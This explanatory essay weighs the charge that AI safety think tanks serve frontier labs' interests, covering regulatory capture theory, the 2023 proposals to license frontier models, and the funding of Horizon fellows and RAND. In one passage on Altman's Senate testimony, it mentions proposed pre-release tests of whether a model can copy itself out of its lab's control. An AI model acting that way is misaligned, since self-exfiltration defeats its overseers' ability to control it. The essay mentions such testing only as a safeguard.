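# Are AI Safety Think Tanks Extensions of Frontier Lab Interests?

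## The groups, the companies and the charge of regulatory capture

AI safety groups are nonprofit organisations whose policy work centres on severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as AI helping people build biological weapons or humans losing control of AI systems. The rules they propose fall mostly on frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others. Since 2023, various critics have accused the groups of serving these companies. The most common version of the charge is that safety rules act as a moat, a lasting barrier that protects very large labs from smaller or open-source rivals that cannot afford to comply.

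### The groups and their money

Safety groups do different jobs. Research institutes write papers and sometimes model legislation. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Institute for Law & AI specialise in AI, while RAND, a much older American institute known for its defence work, also studies many other subjects. Advocacy groups such as Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobby legislators and campaign in public. Fellowship programmes such as the Horizon Institute for Public Service in Washington and the Talos Network in Europe train people for policy work and help them find it. Third-party evaluators test a lab's models or check its safety practices; the best known are METR and Apollo Research.

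An evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the lab gives it access, so it has more to lose from a quarrel with the lab than an advocacy group, which can do its job without any lab's cooperation.

Much of the groups' money comes from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and its grantees include Horizon, RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Future of Life Institute is a partial exception, with a large endowment from a 2021 cryptocurrency gift by Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin. A foundation grant does not in itself tie a group to an AI company. Critics reply that people and shareholdings create the tie, since some donors to safety work own part of Anthropic.

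### Who makes the charge

Accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, say safety campaigners give a moral justification to companies that want protection from competition. Open-source advocates say duties designed for companies with full control of their models cannot work for models that anyone may download and alter, so these duties favour labs that keep their models closed. AI-ethics researchers say talk of future catastrophe distracts from the harms companies cause now. Some safety advocates say their colleagues have grown too close to the labs to demand that the labs stop.

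Vice President JD Vance also voiced this suspicion at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, quotes him as saying that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, officials ought to ask whether it would benefit the people or the incumbent.

Those who allege regulatory capture have interests too. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a tactic in which an industry complains of capture to block rules it dislikes. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, doubt the sincerity of some corporate accusers, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among other examples. An accuser's self-interest does not make the accusation false, any more than a safety group's funding makes its proposals bad.

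### Stigler, the Baptists and the bootleggers

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. The idea goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though it has been associated with the article ever since.

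In Stigler's account, a rule that keeps out competitors is worth a great deal to each of a few producers and costs each of millions of consumers very little. The producers therefore have reason to lobby, fund campaigns and offer officials jobs after they leave politics, while hardly any consumer has reason even to find out about the rule. An essay in ProMarket (2021) traces this step to the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that small groups act together more easily than large ones. Even admirers think Stigler overstated his conclusion. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five core weaknesses of Stigler's article, and its main example is his famous sentence about industry acquiring regulation.

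Safety groups have no obvious place in this account, since they are neither producers nor an unorganised public. Bruce Yandle, another American economist, added a role for groups like them in 1983 with "Baptists and bootleggers". Some American states and towns banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, also liked the bans because they shut their legal competitors for one day a week. The bootleggers had money at stake but could not give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans. The Baptists did, without the two groups ever having to meet.

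R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made much the same comparison in 2023. It is less insulting than it sounds, because Yandle's Baptists were sincere. For the same reason, a safety group cannot answer the charge by proving its sincerity. The theory also requires a bootlegger, meaning a company that stands to gain from the rule and wants it to pass. If the supposed bootleggers spend heavily to defeat a bill, the coalition lacks the corporate half that the theory requires.

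Wei and colleagues use a stricter definition of capture, adapted from the later academic literature. It requires both a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence that caused it, so a good rule that companies lobbied for would not count. Their definition is wider than Stigler's in one respect, since it includes lobbying to weaken or prevent rules. A lab that blocks a useful safety law has therefore captured policy, as has one that obtains a licence requirement to shut out rivals.

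### Three claims inside the charge

The claim that a safety group is an extension of the labs may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The direction claim is that labs steer what safety groups propose. If it were true, labs would support the groups' bills, or at least not oppose them, and the drafting history would lead back to a company. A lab's fierce opposition to a bill is therefore strong evidence against the claim, at least for that lab and that bill. It is weaker evidence about other labs, since they are rivals and may support what the first opposes. Public positions also need checking against private ones. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and one congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose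 AI. A company can therefore say nothing about a bill, or even speak well of it, while a trade association it funds lobbies against it.

The technology industry's record gives the direction claim little initial support. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds technology companies "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition in recent decades", and adds that large firms have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. The paper opposes a central government regulator for AI, and the opposite finding would have helped its argument. That makes this finding somewhat more credible, though AI might be different.

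The dependence claim is that money, access or personal ties lead safety groups to go easy on labs. If it is true, some critical reports go unwritten and some broken promises go unchallenged. A group might fight a lab over one bill and still overlook the lab's conduct elsewhere, so a lab's opposition to a bill is weak evidence either way. Silence is hard to measure, and a group may keep quiet because it has nothing to complain about. A better test is to compare how groups treat different labs. If the claim is true, a group with ties to one lab should treat it more gently than another lab that has done the same thing, and groups without ties should be harsher than groups with them.

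People can depend on company money without changing their minds for it. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people whose sincere commitments "happen to line up with theirs". The money then influences who can afford to keep working. Other interviewees thought that think tanks could become like university departments that rely on company funding, and one worried that auditors absorb the industry's outlook by attending the same events as people in the industry.

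The effect claim is that the rules safety groups seek favour large labs, regardless of who wrote them or why. If so, compliance costs would be higher relative to firm size for small firms than for large ones, and some small firms would leave the market or never enter it. This would not by itself be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, because it could happen without any industry influence. It would be a drawback of the policy, to be weighed against any gain in safety.

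A lab's opposition to a bill is weak evidence against the effect claim. Suppose a law would cost a large lab $10 million a year but cripple a smaller rival, whose customers would then bring the lab $4 million a year. The lab would lose $6 million a year overall, so it would lobby against the law even though the rival would be hurt far more. Its opposition would show that it expects to lose, but not who would lose most. Companies also fear what a first law may lead to, and they can misjudge their own interests.

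### What a fixed cost does to firms of different sizes

Economists have long known the pattern behind the effect claim from other industries. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) recounts two examples from Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's who revised the theory. Proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective costs so much that established companies manage it far better than small innovators. Congress meant the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 to make banks safer, but they also led many smaller banks to exit. Peltzman argues that a rule may do good on balance and still reduce competition.

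Some invented figures show how this could work in AI. Suppose a law requires every developer to write a safety plan, test its models and hire an outside auditor. This costs $10 million a year regardless of the developer's size, so the burden on each firm is $10 million divided by its annual revenue. Now suppose legislators add a coverage threshold, which is the amount of computing power, training cost or revenue above which a law applies to a developer. They set it at $500 million of annual revenue.

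| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no threshold | Cost as a share of revenue, $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Mid-sized firm | $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| Start-up | $10 million | 100% | 0% |

Without the threshold, the law would take all of the start-up's revenue and a negligible share of the giant's. The threshold removes the start-up's burden entirely, but the mid-sized firm's burden is still twenty times the giant's relative to revenue. It also creates a step, since a company with revenue of $499 million pays nothing and one with $501 million pays about 2%. The effect claim is therefore weakest for start-ups, on whose behalf people usually make it, and stronger for mid-sized developers just above the threshold.

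In reality, a giant with twenty models would have more to test than a firm with one, which narrows the gap, but the gap widens if the giant already does some of the required work. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, defend documentation duties partly because they cost little to developers who already plan to do similar work, and note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly committed to the most burdensome items, such as risk assessments. That is a fair answer to a big lab that complains of red tape, but it also supports the critics. If the giant in the table already spends the $10 million voluntarily, the law adds nothing to its costs, while the mid-sized firm has to pay the full amount.

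*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a law professor's case against technology-specific legislation, describes dominant companies doing this on purpose by promoting their internal habits as "best practices" that they know competitors with fewer resources or a different technical design will struggle to follow. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said some companies support regulation for the same reason. The direction and effect claims overlap here, and it matters a good deal whether a safety group took its proposal from a lab's own policy or the lab adopted the policy because outsiders pressed for it.

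One might also object to revenue as the yardstick. An economist at a US think tank told Wei and colleagues that the worry about rules shutting out newcomers "just simply doesn't apply" once a single training run costs a billion dollars. Ten million dollars is 1% of that, and an entrant who can raise the billion can presumably raise another ten million. This seems right for anyone who wants to train a frontier model from scratch, but it has less force for the many smaller companies that adapt models released by others. Even if a threshold exempts them from every duty in the law, they would suffer if the law led a large developer to stop releasing models for download.

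The choice of threshold also matters. Casper and colleagues admit that computing power and training cost are poor proxies for danger. They still defend using them for rules about process, such as a duty to register a model, where the worst result of a badly placed line is some unnecessary paperwork. For rules that forbid a model's release, they would want a much more careful analysis of costs and benefits. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes triggers based on the company instead of the model, such as its total yearly spending on AI research and development. Companies also lobby over thresholds. One European researcher told Wei and colleagues about attempts to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. Those attempts sought exemption from the rules, which is the opposite of moat-building.

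### What researchers have found

The study by Wei and colleagues is the most direct academic evidence on how AI companies influence American policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, and asked which channels of influence mattered most. Agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Companies do this, for instance, by warning of a race with China or by publishing voluntary standards that then become the template for law. Advocacy through meetings and dinners came up in 13 interviews, and the capture of academic research through funding and computing resources in 10. Information management, chiefly withholding information, came up in nine. The social and technical prestige of company figures and the capture of the media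 each came up in seven.

Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One was the economist who spoke about billion-dollar training runs. The other said AI companies were not yet seeking protection from competitors because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds, because the largest labs now take in billions of dollars a year. Most of the experts also did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

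These findings are evidence against the moat theory, but they have limits. The sample was small and not random, and it included no founders or investors, the people most likely to complain about compliance costs. The lead author held a fellowship at RAND, one of the organisations that critics accuse, and RAND's centre for technology and security policy carried out the work. The interviews also took place before the main American fights over frontier AI laws. They focused on companies' influence on government and included only a few remarks about think tanks, so they offer little evidence on the dependence claim.

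Metcalf (2025) starts from the opposite worry. *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, published in *AI & Society*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, in which powerful organisations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, and that few authors have raised the alarm. Dickinson takes from it three conditions that make an industry prone to capture: rapid innovation, companies that know far more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. Frontier AI clearly meets all three. But the same conditions would also help a company that wanted weak rules, so they don't show which kind of capture to expect. Metcalf's argument supports caution in drafting rules, and it would apply even to safety groups that had taken no money from anyone.

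The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The count shows how often journalists reported such behaviour, but it does not show that the behaviour changed a law.

Nonprofits and companies also differ in what they submit to regulators. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, civil society organisations' comments cited 2.32 times as many sources as businesses' comments, and about 3.4 times as many research articles. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited 1.67 times as many sources as the businesses.

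Tran and colleagues conclude that civil society organisations act as "honest brokers" who widen the range of options available to officials. That conclusion is generous, because they recorded what commenters cited, not what they asked for. A group that took its proposals from a lab could cite sources for them as thoroughly as an independent group could. The study also did not separate safety groups from the rest of civil society. On how often organisations cite their own work, it found that 38 commenters produced about 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses.

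## The 2023 proposals to license frontier models

A licence requirement makes a company get the government's permission before it acts, whereas most regulation punishes violations afterwards. Banks, airlines, drug makers and power stations already work under licences. For a few months in 2023 it seemed possible that frontier labs would too, because OpenAI publicly asked for a licence requirement and senators from both parties liked the idea. Many of the arguments critics still make about barriers to competition come from the reaction to that proposal.

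### Altman's testimony

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He also proposed that models pass set tests before release, for instance on whether they can copy themselves out of the lab's control, and that outside experts audit the results. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large corporations ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

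Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of the day did not need a licensing agency, but that one would be needed as the industry approached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. His proposal therefore put no burden on OpenAI for GPT-4, the model it was then selling.

He also raised the moat objection himself, saying that one danger of an agency was a burden that a company like OpenAI could handle and a smaller one could not. He said the pressure should therefore fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He suggested a threshold based on computing power or, preferably, on capabilities, such as helping someone create a new biological agent. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, also wanted an agency but warned of regulatory capture. He said lawmakers might appear to act while the rules merely kept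 out "the little players".

When Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman said he expected only a few companies to build the most advanced models in any case. He saw danger in that, but also a benefit, because a regulator would have fewer companies to watch. That benefit ought to worry a critic, because an agency that finds five companies easier to supervise than fifty has its own reason to keep the number at five, even if nobody has lobbied it.

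Large technology companies disagreed about licensing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon echoed Altman's call, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. But IBM's witness at the hearing, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. IBM could have afforded a licence as easily as OpenAI could, so size alone does not explain which companies supported licensing.

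### The "Frontier AI Regulation" paper

Less than two months after the hearing, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out how such a system might work. The paper has 24 authors, and the table below counts each one once, under their first listed affiliation.

| Employer | Authors | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies and their research labs | 7 | OpenAI (3), Google DeepMind (2), Microsoft, Cohere For AI |
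| Think tanks and other nonprofits | 9 | Centre for the Governance of AI (3), Brookings Institution, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Center for a New American Security, Centre for International Governance Innovation, Andrew W. Marshall Foundation, Collective Intelligence Project |
| Universities | 6 | Harvard (2), Toronto (2), Cambridge, Washington |
| Law firm | 2 | Akin Gump |

Two of the academics also had ties to OpenAI. Gillian Hadfield of Toronto listed it as an additional affiliation, and Yonadav Shavit of Harvard worked on the paper while he was an OpenAI contractor. The paper credits six people with setting its direction, three from labs and three from nonprofits. It credits only three of the six with writing: Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI.

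Two of the three main writers worked for a company whose chief executive had just asked the Senate for a licensing agency, which is evidence for the direction claim. But it does not show which way the influence ran. Leung had helped to found the Centre for the Governance of AI before she joined OpenAI, so the idea could just as easily have passed from the safety group to the lab. OpenAI was also not alone in asking for licensing. The paper quotes Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, as saying "we need a licensing regime". The paper also states that the people named on it do not commit their employers to its contents.

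Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They argue that ordinary product rules would fall short because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably stop people misusing a model after its release, and models spread quickly. Their best example of rapid spread is Meta's LLaMA. Meta shared it only with approved researchers in February 2023, but users had posted it on several websites within a week.

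The proposed system has three parts. Experts, companies and civil society would write safety standards. Developers would have to give regulators information about their work, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. Governments would enforce the standards with fines or possibly licences. The initial standards would require a developer to assess a model's risks, let outsiders examine the model, base the terms of release on the risks found, and keep monitoring it after release.

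Anderljung and colleagues treat licences as the strictest of several options. They think licences are warranted only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and say that licensing the systems of 2023 might have burdened developers excessively. A licence to deploy a model would resemble the approval of a new drug. A licence to develop one would go further, and they defend it on the grounds that thieves can steal a model before its release and that a lab may heavily use a model it never releases. To get a development licence, a company might have to show that it could protect the model from theft. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organisations that would struggle with the cost.

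### How a licence could become a moat

Andreessen had made the accelerationist case a month before the paper came out. His June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his venture capital firm a16z published, applies Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers to AI. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act as a precedent, writing that the banks that were "too big to fail" before it are now much larger.

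A licence adds a barrier beyond the cost of compliance, because permission takes time. If an agency took six months to decide and a start-up spent $20 million a month on staff and rented chips, the start-up would spend $120 million before it could sell anything. An established lab's next model would be delayed too, but the lab could keep selling its current one.

Andreessen also thinks that anyone at a university, think tank or activist group who receives a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. This part of the argument is weak, because Yandle's bootleggers profited from the ban on their competitors, whereas a think tank employee on a foundation grant gains nothing when a start-up fails to get a licence. Such an employee does have an interest in people continuing to worry about AI, but not in limiting competition among AI companies. Andreessen's own firm invests in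 AI companies, and Fortune (2023) reports that he repeated the comparison in July on a podcast that it sponsored.

He did not want to restrain the large labs in any other way. *Why AI Will Save the World* ends with a plan that would let them build as fast and aggressively as they can, as long as the government does not protect them.

Open-source advocates worried more about the conditions of a licence than its price. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy and alter the model, and the developer can no longer monitor its users or withdraw it. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to be able to monitor users and withdraw models, and suggested delaying open release until it "appears sufficiently safe". A company that publishes its model's weights cannot meet such conditions, however much it spends on compliance.

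In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review why a large company might welcome that. He said some large companies would rather not compete with open-source models, so they were stoking fear of human extinction, which lobbyists were using to argue for laws that would badly damage open source. A free model limits what a lab can charge for a slightly better one, so the lab could charge more if a rule stopped the free model.

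In posts on X at about the same time, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture through "massive corporate lobbying". He argued that if their warnings led governments to end open-source research through regulation, a handful of companies would control the systems through which people get most of their information. Hassabis publicly rejected the accusation. LeCun's employer, Meta, had released Llama 2 for download that July, so it had as much to lose from a licence as OpenAI had to gain. Neither Ng nor LeCun showed that any company had invented its concerns, and researchers with no product to sell had been voicing the same concerns for years.

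Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made the most developed version of the open-source argument. He had given Anderljung and colleagues comments on their paper, and he published his reply within days after it appeared. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) starts from the premise that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, just as no manufacturer can build a computer that can't be used for blackmail. He concludes that a regulator who insists on safe models must deny the public access to the models themselves and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.

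People inside the labs would still have the full model. They could retrain it for new tasks, study its workings and use it to build its successor, and each round would widen their lead. Licensing would make this worse, because a newcomer would need permission even to develop a model as good as the incumbents already had. The licensing board would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world, which would make it extremely valuable to capture. Howard preferred rules on high-risk uses, liability for people who cause harm, and compulsory disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

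This argument is better than Andreessen's because it still works if everyone involved is honest. But it relies on an exaggerated version of the proposal. The paper doesn't require a guarantee against all misuse, and it would allow a model to be released without new restrictions if assessors found that it posed no severe risk. Howard's figures are also evidence against a lasting barrier to competition. He estimates that training a leading model costs about $100 million, and points out that every company on a list of the world's 2,000 largest could afford that. So the companies he describes as shut out would mostly be small ones, or ones that wanted to give their models away.

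Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected on different grounds. On 10 June 2023 they published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, subtitled "Non-proliferation only benefits incumbents", on their blog, then called AI Snake Oil. They argued that the cost of training a given model keeps falling, so governments would have to police more and more developers to keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them. They also argued that licensing would concentrate the market, which they considered a safety problem in itself, because when thousands of products run on one company's model, a single security flaw exposes all of them.

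Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor all say that licensing would fail to stop the spread of models and would shut out competitors. Both claims can be true only if the licence binds some developers and not others, since a rule that nobody can enforce should not hurt competition either. A start-up with an office, investors and customers has to obey the law, while a criminal group or a hostile state can ignore it. Licensing would then burden honest small developers the most and bring the least safety. It would still reduce the number of dangerous models in circulation, because most developers are honest, but the value of that reduction depends on how much harm a single leaked model could do.

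### Thresholds and the authors' own warnings

The paper anticipated much of this. It says that regulation "can increase the power of incumbents" even when the regulator is expert, and that licensing could centralise power in the companies that hold licences. It also warns that officials who depend on companies for technical knowledge will drift towards the companies' views. To counter this, it suggests independent expertise, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, staff rotation, and a waiting period before former regulators may work for companies they regulated. It also calls for powers to stop licensed companies abusing their dominance.

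All of this depends on a well-funded agency. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the May hearing and favoured regulation, said that even if Congress created ten new agencies, the companies would "run circles around 'em" unless the agencies had money and scientists. Anderljung and colleagues agreed that government needed far more expertise than it had.

Altman answered the moat objection by pointing to the threshold, but how well that works depends on what the threshold measures. Anderljung and colleagues disagreed about how to define frontier AI. Some preferred to define it by its aim of pushing beyond existing capabilities, for example as any model trained with more compute than those already on the market. A start-up would then need no licence until it overtook the leaders, and the moat would almost disappear. The paper's main definition is based on danger, so a company that reached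 a dangerous level two years after OpenAI would need the same licence, with less money and no income from an earlier product.

Danger is the more sensible thing to regulate, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous if four earlier models can do the same. But a threshold based on danger tends to reach smaller companies over time. Altman told the Senate that a computing threshold might have to change as developers found more efficient methods. If the same capability needs less computing power each year, the regulator must keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction brings in developers with smaller budgets.

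This case supports the effect claim more strongly than the other two. The people who proposed licensing conceded the risk in print, and Altman did so under oath. The size of the effect is unknown because no frontier licence came into force.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

OpenAI's lobbying in the European Union is some evidence against the claim that it wanted strict rules in order to shut out its rivals. Some of the legislators writing the EU's AI Act wanted to class general-purpose models as high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties. In June 2023 *Time* published documents, obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests, which showed that OpenAI had lobbied against this. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, the company argued that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although customers might put it to high-risk uses. The text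 that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and gave their developers fewer duties.

About a week after his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. Two days later, he said the company had no plans to leave.

OpenAI's position can be read as consistent, since it wanted rules for powerful future models but not rules that treated a chatbot like a medical device. A less charitable reading is that it supported a rule that was years away and fought one that would have applied soon. Neither reading fits a company trying to use regulation to keep out competitors, because the European duties OpenAI opposed would have burdened smaller developers more. Both are consistent with the gap between companies' public and private positions that Wei and colleagues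 heard about.

In this episode, OpenAI and at least one safety group also lobbied on opposite sides in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute had campaigned to bring general-purpose systems into the Act. That weakens the direction claim, though it doesn't explain the authorship of the July paper. The case offers little evidence about dependence. Co-authorship shows that some safety researchers were close to lab employees, but not that the researchers held anything back.

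### How licensing lost support in Washington

In September 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for legislation that included a licensing body for advanced models. Congress never passed it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 took up the paper's milder idea of reporting. Developers had to inform the government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations but did not need its permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

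Politico reported in May 2024 that a new, loose coalition of lobbyists led by IBM and Meta was gaining the upper hand in Washington. It also included the chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI start-ups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that strict safety rules would let China overtake America in AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House task force on AI and had been talking to IBM and its allies for months, called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path". His co-chair Ted Lieu, who had said the year before that advanced AI left him "freaked out", now wanted to know exactly what harm a new law would prevent.

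The lobbying may not have changed either man's mind, since Lieu's question was fair and safety advocates had not answered it to his satisfaction. Still, most of the corporate money and access that Politico described belonged to opponents of licences. Meta was a frontier lab that could easily afford to comply, and licences would supposedly have protected it from competitors. It fought them because its strategy depended on giving models away, so the labs did not have a common interest for a safety group to serve.

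Some safety advocates kept calling for licensing after OpenAI had stopped. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill that would have required permits for the most capable systems. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his request for a licensing agency two years earlier. By then, competitors with freely downloadable models, several of them Chinese, had greatly narrowed OpenAI's lead. If OpenAI had wanted licences as protection from such competitors, it would have had more reason to ask for them in 2025 than in 2023.

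## Horizon fellows and RAND in Washington, 2023

In October 2023, a month after Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published their licensing framework, Politico reported that an AI fellow in Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI and that the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding the fellow's salary. In December, Politico reported on RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI. Brendan Bordelon wrote both stories, and critics of safety groups have relied on them since.

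### The Horizon fellows

Most Horizon fellows are specialists in AI or biotechnology who spend a year or two in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a nonprofit may pay them while they work for the government. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised Politico's findings. Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen fellows. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators whom Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was relying on to lead on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for House and Senate committees involved in AI rules.

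Lazzaro called this influence covert, which is unfair to the funder because Open Philanthropy had publicly invited applications before the first placements in 2022. *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, a grant record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, puts the cost of that year's group at $2,869,940. Open Philanthropy's list of fellows and their hosts includes the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on privacy and civil rights.

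Horizon's later income is harder to trace. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, but in the tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, the largest sums for 2024 came through the National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million). Both run donor-advised funds, which don't have to name the donor when they pass on money. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it accepts no corporate or government money. A lab employee or investor could still give through such a fund, and outsiders would have no way to know.

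Apart from the fellow who had worked at OpenAI, the links to the labs were mainly through Open Philanthropy. It was an early backer of OpenAI, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* noted. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

One of the critics Politico quoted, Deborah Raji, a Berkeley computer scientist who studies how to audit algorithms, contended that Open Philanthropy wanted licences because they would secure the lead of the companies in its network. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* repeats Raji's comment that a licence requirement "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". The remark about monopolies is the effect claim, and it is a fair point, since the people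 who proposed licences had conceded it. The remark about Open Philanthropy's motive is closer to the direction claim, and the only evidence Raji offered for it was the network of ties.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules for frontier models would impose costs specifically on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and so help start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had advised the Biden White House, thought that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would favour today's leading companies. Who is right depends on the threshold at which the rules apply. Levine also said that Open Philanthropy was separate from Horizon, and that Horizon's founders had run the fellowship as Open Philanthropy consultants only until they could set up their own organisation.

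Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further than Raji. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes him as saying that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write laws. This assumes that the staffers were acting for the industry, which needed proof. A foundation had paid them, and its donors and officers had ties to two AI companies. Politico did not report any lab instructing a fellow, or any fellow writing part of a bill to suit a lab.

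Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. It also said that it does not screen applicants for their views. Its congressional placements lean slightly Republican, nine offices to six, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. This is reasonable evidence that Horizon does not impose a shared view on its fellows, but it doesn't fully answer Stretton, who also objected that fellows worked on policy in which their funder had an interest. A funder can influence an office by choosing which kind of expertise to subsidise, even if it gives no instructions.

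In May 2024 Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a "roadmap" for AI policy. Its most prominent recommendation was $32 billion a year in public spending on AI research, and it did not propose a licence requirement. If the fellows were there to obtain licences to benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, they failed in the three offices where they were best placed. Blumenthal's framework did include licences, but Altman and Microsoft's president had publicly asked for them, so he hardly needed a fellow to suggest the idea.

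The arrangement was not new. Winters (2022) described in *Playing Both Sides* how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office while Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies.

### RAND and the executive order

RAND's case comes closer to a test of direction because it concerns the text of a particular policy. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in the Biden White House until June 2022. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October, the month Biden signed his executive order on AI. The funder's records list at least four other gifts to RAND, totaling $16 million.

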